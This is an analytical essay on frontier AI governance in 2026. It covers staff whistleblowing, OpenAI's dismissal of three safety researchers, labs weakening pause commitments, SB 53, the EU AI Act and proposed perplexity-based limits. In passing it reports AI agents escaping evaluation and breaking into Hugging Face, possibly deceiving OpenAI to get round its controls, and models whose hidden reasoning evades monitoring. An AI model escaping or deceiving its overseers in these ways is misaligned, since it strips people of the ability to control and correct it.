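Staff can only warn about what they are allowed to see. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped promising all staff with regular clearance an unredacted copy of its risk reports. It now promises the unredacted copy to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. The change protects secrets as the company grows, but fewer people can notice a false claim in a report.

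The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Google 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Individual measures were marked out of 10. xAI had told the Institute that its policy explicitly covered only breaches of law. In its 2026 index, the Institute found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

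### Jacob Coxon and the pacing letter

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

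Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its policy would not have covered his objection, which was to the company's strategy.

*Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is a good sign that a senior employee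 felt able to write this under his own name, though what he wrote is alarming.

Over the summer, other staff, including Jasmine Wang of OpenAI and employees of other major developers, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, describes the letter. A joint letter is safer for each person who signs it, because a company can dismiss one critic more easily than a large group.

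Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon after Coxon resigned. Staff pressure may have influenced them, but METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face attack only two weeks earlier, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worried that new model designs would let AI reason without writing its steps down, which would make the AI harder to monitor. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and he had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that he also had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

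On September 1, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more capable but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the story "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened a leak investigation, according to the Journal. Security staff asked three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

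| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never leaked confidential information |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

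Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies on October 8 that dismissals like theirs were discouraging open discussion.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the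 firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and different for each person. The differences alone are poor evidence of a pretext, since an investigation into one leak can turn up unrelated breaches by several people. The leak inquiry also explains the timing, even if OpenAI had no wish to punish critics. However, OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of being the source for the article, and outsiders can't assess a breach that the company won't describe.

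OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lists the use of unauthorised communication channels and disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI can therefore dismiss someone for how they raised a concern and still say it didn't punish them for raising it. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley. His account is more plausible if other employees used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's is more plausible if it has dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar conduct.

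SB 53 might only partly help the three. Balesni's talks with a director and an executive could be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe the new designs posed a catastrophic danger. His conversations with Greenblatt, and Korbak's with METR, would not be protected. If OpenAI and the three agreed, an independent lawyer could read the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

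In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Secrets and warnings

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. Weeks before the dismissals became public, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A leak could also cause the harm that the three researchers feared. Competitors who learned how to build a more capable model that hides its reasoning might do so, and Pachocki himself had warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

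A company's secrecy can also hide danger, because an employee can't fully explain why a secret design is unsafe without describing it. She can take the details to a regulator, who can keep them confidential, and OpenAI lets staff do this without telling the company first. But a regulator may not understand the problem or have any power over it, and might not act on a warning about a design that is unwise but legal.

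According to OpenAI's policy, EU law can also protect European staff who disclose concerns publicly if, for example, earlier reports led to no action in time or they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent. An OpenAI employee who speaks to a newspaper might therefore be protected in Paris but not in San Francisco.

Even a justified dismissal can deter other employees from reporting problems. Suppose five employees know about a skipped test, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If a dismissal frightens them and each person's chance falls to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 23 per cent. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI could check whether staff are afraid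 by having an outside body survey them anonymously.

Employees' fear of losing their jobs for talking to auditors matters more now that OpenAI has embedded assessors, who need staff to tell them where to look. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. With a list of forbidden subjects, like the one Anthropic uses for METR, and an approved messaging system, an employee would know before a conversation whether she could be fired for it. The list should still let her say that a secret design worries her, even if she can't say how it works.

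### Does the channel work?

A company that receives no warnings in a year may have no problems, or its staff may not trust the people who answer them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand their company's policy. A count of reports is therefore more useful if the company also publishes how long people waited for an answer and how many reports were anonymous, since a rising share of anonymous reports could mean that trust is falling.

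The best evidence that a company takes staff warnings seriously would be decisions that changed because of them, such as a launch that managers delayed or a test that staff repeated. The company could describe these decisions without naming anyone. It could also check what happens to the people who report concerns. If 10 per cent of staff normally leave in a year, about 2 of every 20 people who report a concern would be expected to leave. If 5 or more left, somebody independent should ask why, because that would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

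No major developer appears to publish figures on how it handles reports from staff. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed eight companies and gave each a zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work, including outcomes, speed and retaliation. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI does not promise to publish any of this. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates and plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but does not promise to publish the number of reports.

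SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual summary of employee reports that reach the state, starting in 2027. The summary will be anonymous and combine reports from all the companies, so readers may not be able to tell which developer the warnings concern. It won't include reports that employees make only inside their company.

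## Keeping, changing and enforcing commitments

Employees can report that their company has broken a promise, but the company can also rewrite the promise, and competition gives it a strong reason to. A developer that stops work on a dangerous model alone loses customers and staff while its rivals continue. If a rival builds the model anyway, the public is hardly any safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated.

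In the invented example below, each cell gives the company's benefit first and its rival's second.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| Company races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

If the rival slows down, the company gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down too. If the rival races, the company gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Both therefore race and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both slowed down.

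The example assumes that winning the race benefits the winner. If a company's leaders think that racing might kill everyone, themselves included, they might value racing ahead of a slow rival at only 5. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it could be sure that the other would too. That problem is much easier to solve, because the companies would need a way to check on each other but nobody would have to force them to slow down. A company that can't check on its rivals might race in either case, so the fact that they are all racing doesn't show which problem they have.

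*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that caution can also benefit a company. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the recruiting effect but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, so spreading them faster does not justify speeding up the field.

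### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would remove one company from the race at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought very powerful AI could be one to two years away, and OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic.

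Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements downward if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

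This reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one public model, a second, equally capable model gives them little more. The reasoning works badly for misalignment, because each new model is another chance to lose control. If five companies each run a model that has a 1 per cent chance of escaping in a year, the chance that at least one escapes is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵), and the fifth company adds almost as much to that risk as the first.

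Several developers measure their risks against what competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. If every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, they can all lower their standards when that company does.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever its safeguards fell behind their abilities. By May 2025, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that the new policy does not require Anthropic to pause if it lacks a "significant lead" over a competitor.

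Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that he understood the change but feared that danger could now build up gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

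Anthropic's reasons are serious, but they applied equally in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause matters little unless pausing would hurt the company, which is mainly when a rival is close behind, and the new policy removes the promise in that situation. The old policy also had a weakness, because a company that must pause when its model reaches a threshold has a motive to find that the model hasn't quite reached it. The new policy may make Anthropic more candid about its models but leave outsiders with fewer commitments to hold it to.

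A developer can also make its restraint conditional on everyone else's. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on Tech Trenches. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will never slow down. That criticism is about right for now, but it would be too harsh if someone built a way to verify that developers had slowed down.

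Anthropic postponed a training run that autumn without waiting for anyone else. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed in October a delay of "more than a month", among the risks listed in the prospectus for its share sale. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, as Tech Trenches accepts. But Anthropic chose to delay, and it also decides when it has done enough to start again.

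OpenAI is also changing its main set of promises, the Preparedness Framework. In August, it said it was rewriting the document, which largely dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI said the rewrite was part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the Hugging Face attack. The old text clearly needed work, but the 2025 version also requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level, and the company began rewriting it just as that duty was about to have practical consequences. The first thing to check in the new version is whether it keeps the duty to halt.

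### How well the commitments score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent.

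They also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best practice on each criterion from the twelve companies' frameworks. For example, if one company scores 80 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10 and 60, their averages are 50 and 35, but a company that adopted the better practice on each would average 70.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined |
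|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: deciding how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies have the least excuse because they can copy existing practices, such as banks' internal audit departments. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated risk officer in detail. Analysis is harder because nobody knows how to quantify some of these risks reliably, and even the combined score is low. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet listed.

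The 18 per cent shouldn't be read as a measure of how safe the companies are, because SaferAI both wrote and applied the criteria, and a young industry was bound to do badly compared with nuclear power. The more useful finding is that companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" where they should say whether they would pause. Readers then can't predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They scored the frameworks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

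*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public behaviour of 16 companies against eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it.

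The Future of Life Institute's index mixes the two approaches and covers many practices besides the frameworks. It used 33 indicators in six areas when Stelling and colleagues compared it with their own work. Anthropic also ranked first in the latest edition, from July 2026.

A company's written commitments can be stronger or weaker than its practice. A developer with a strict framework that its staff ignore would score well with SaferAI, while one that tests its models thoroughly but publishes two vague pages would score badly. Even scores for conduct depend mostly on what companies disclose. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had let the evaluation continue after the escapes in May, but only someone with access to its records could have lowered its score for that.

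### What the law enforces

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises legal requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. The justification requirement partly addresses the complaint that developers weaken their commitments without explanation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

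The definition of an incident leaves gaps. Several of its categories require death or injury, so they would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody. Lawyers would have to argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether their actions showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The fine would therefore matter mainly for the publicity and any lawsuits that followed.

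An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT‑5.3‑Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Companies that write their own safety rules can also interpret them afterwards, unless a court or regulator disagrees.

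Companies may also write one document for the law and another for themselves. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal obligations, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. thezvi points out that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies have an innocent reason to separate the two, since a lawyer will advise against making an ambitious goal legally binding. But if the state can enforce only the compliance document, the company's most demanding promises remain voluntary.

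The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can show compliance by following a code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, that could be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both.

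Illinois will require audits. Readers of a published framework can see what the company promised, but an auditor with access to its records can check whether staff ran the tests on time and what happened when a model failed one. The value of these audits depends largely on who pays the auditor and what happens after a bad report. thezvi supports audits but doubts they will have much force, and thinks a company could satisfy the rules with a risk report that reveals little. New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027.

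Enforcement has barely begun. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents is the most serious attempt so far to hold a frontier developer legally responsible for losing control of its models. At the end of November the lawsuit was only weeks old, and its allegations had not yet been tested in court.

### Slowing down together

A law that makes each company follow its own framework doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each can still write a weak one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have taught researchers little. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed that even one or two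 more years of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents would do as a group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

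Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which he considers the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The order makes sense because a company that can see its rivals being inspected has less reason to fear they are cheating.

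The second step has a legal problem, because competitors that agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Lawfare has argued that real and perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. Governments could also avoid the problem by imposing the limits themselves.

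Amodei asked for that in his second essay, on November 30. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wants in legislation:

1. Developers assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party it has approved, tests and audits the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
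3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach set levels of ability have to meet matching safety standards, and the authorities can stop those that don't.

The second and fifth principles would let someone outside the company say no, which none of the companies' own frameworks allows. Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

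Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to set up their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. It would turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks, help developers test models before release, and perhaps test some itself. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it.

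Hassabis's model for a standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokers. It is private, but the law requires most brokers to join, it can expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The planned AI body would be independent of government control, so it would probably have no power over a company that didn't join. Its common benchmarks could still help members check whether the others were keeping their promises.

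Meta looks likely to stay out of industry-wide coordination, which Mark Zuckerberg has rejected. He thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, and Jensen Huang calls safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. They have a point about defects that mostly hurt a company's own customers, who can leave. But the public would bear most of the damage from an escaped model and couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers.

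Governments were also cool towards the September essay. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If he is right, they could slow progress there considerably without Meta's consent, at least until another company caught up.

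Other critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build such AI first, AI has benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi asks him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that included every relevant country. This is a good question because only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on who takes part.

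### A limit based on perplexity

To slow down together, companies need to agree on what they are slowing. On November 22, Pachocki proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the *n* tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then:

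log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e* raised to the log-perplexity

Suppose a model gave four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is (ln 64)/4, or about 1.04, and its perplexity is about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

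In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT‑3.5, 0.91 for GPT‑4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. Over this numerically small range, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to finding new mathematics. At a log-perplexity of about 0.76, they began to answer long-standing open problems one after another.

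Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at a perplexity between 0.7 and 0.68. OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A test for a particular danger can't warn of an ability nobody has thought of, but a limit on perplexity would make developers stop and investigate before reaching that range. Perplexity has also been useful since GPT‑2, while companies outgrow ordinary benchmarks every year or two.

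Comparing companies is much harder, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 20 for each. If the first model splits the passage into 25 tokens and the second splits it into 20, their log-perplexities are 0.8 (20/25) and 1.0 (20/20). The first looks far more advanced, although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

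Choosing the text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI measured its models on a held-out snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It can hardly give that code to competitors, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify the scores. A public text would soon stop working as a test, because it would end up in training data and models would memorize it. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new texts and test every company's models on it, but companies would have to give that body access to unreleased models.

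PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's own series may not be consistent either. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text after GPT‑4. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this.

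Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the first stage of training and not the gains from later reinforcement learning or step-by-step reasoning. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi finds little difference between GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT‑4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress made in between. Pachocki admits this weakness and adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score may bring larger gains in intelligence, so the limits would have to be set closer together.

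Altman and Brockman built on the proposal eight days later. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. OpenAI wants developers to pass the first limit only if they can still monitor their models. That is a sensible place to begin, since OpenAI says it is losing the ability to do so. But Pachocki named no first limit or date. His proposal also doesn't specify how to measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until somebody settles those points, the agreement would have no definite terms for a company to break.

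### Who could order a stop

Any limit needs somebody who can enforce it against a company that refuses to stop. Anthropic's proposal for enforcement, a draft federal bill it had been circulating privately, leaked in the autumn of 2026 and caused a dispute. As Wiblin describes the bill, the Commerce Secretary could halt the training of a model only by personally approving a detailed case and taking it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would be enough. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

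Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly meet the standard, because the danger has to be "present or impending". The time limit is also odd, because a 45-day emergency order would be shorter than the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants for every major new model, including those that have shown no sign of danger.

The draft would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. That would have cancelled most of the main laws in California, Illinois and New York. It also listed the states' power to halt a model, but the clause was not properly connected to the rest of the bill, so its effect was unclear. In 2025, Amodei had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported his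 argument that such a ban without a federal plan would leave the public with neither state nor federal protection. The draft did offer a federal law in exchange, but few officials could have used it to halt a model.

Wiblin understands why Anthropic might not want to give the federal government much discretion, after the Trump administration had tried to cut the company off from government work. A hostile official could threaten to stop a training run to win an unrelated concession. Wiblin proposes leaving the power with the states, or at least letting their attorneys general bring cases to the same court. Then a Commerce Secretary who was indifferent, or too friendly with a developer, could not block every case.

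Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states. When Wiblin was writing, the company had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model.

Amodei went further in his November essay, writing in a passage quoted by thezvi that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go beyond it "in most areas". He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, so a developer that had obeyed every AI rule could still be sued for carelessness. This answers much of the criticism, but "in most areas" leaves room for an exception, and the power to stop a model is the one Anthropic had not yet agreed to leave with the states.
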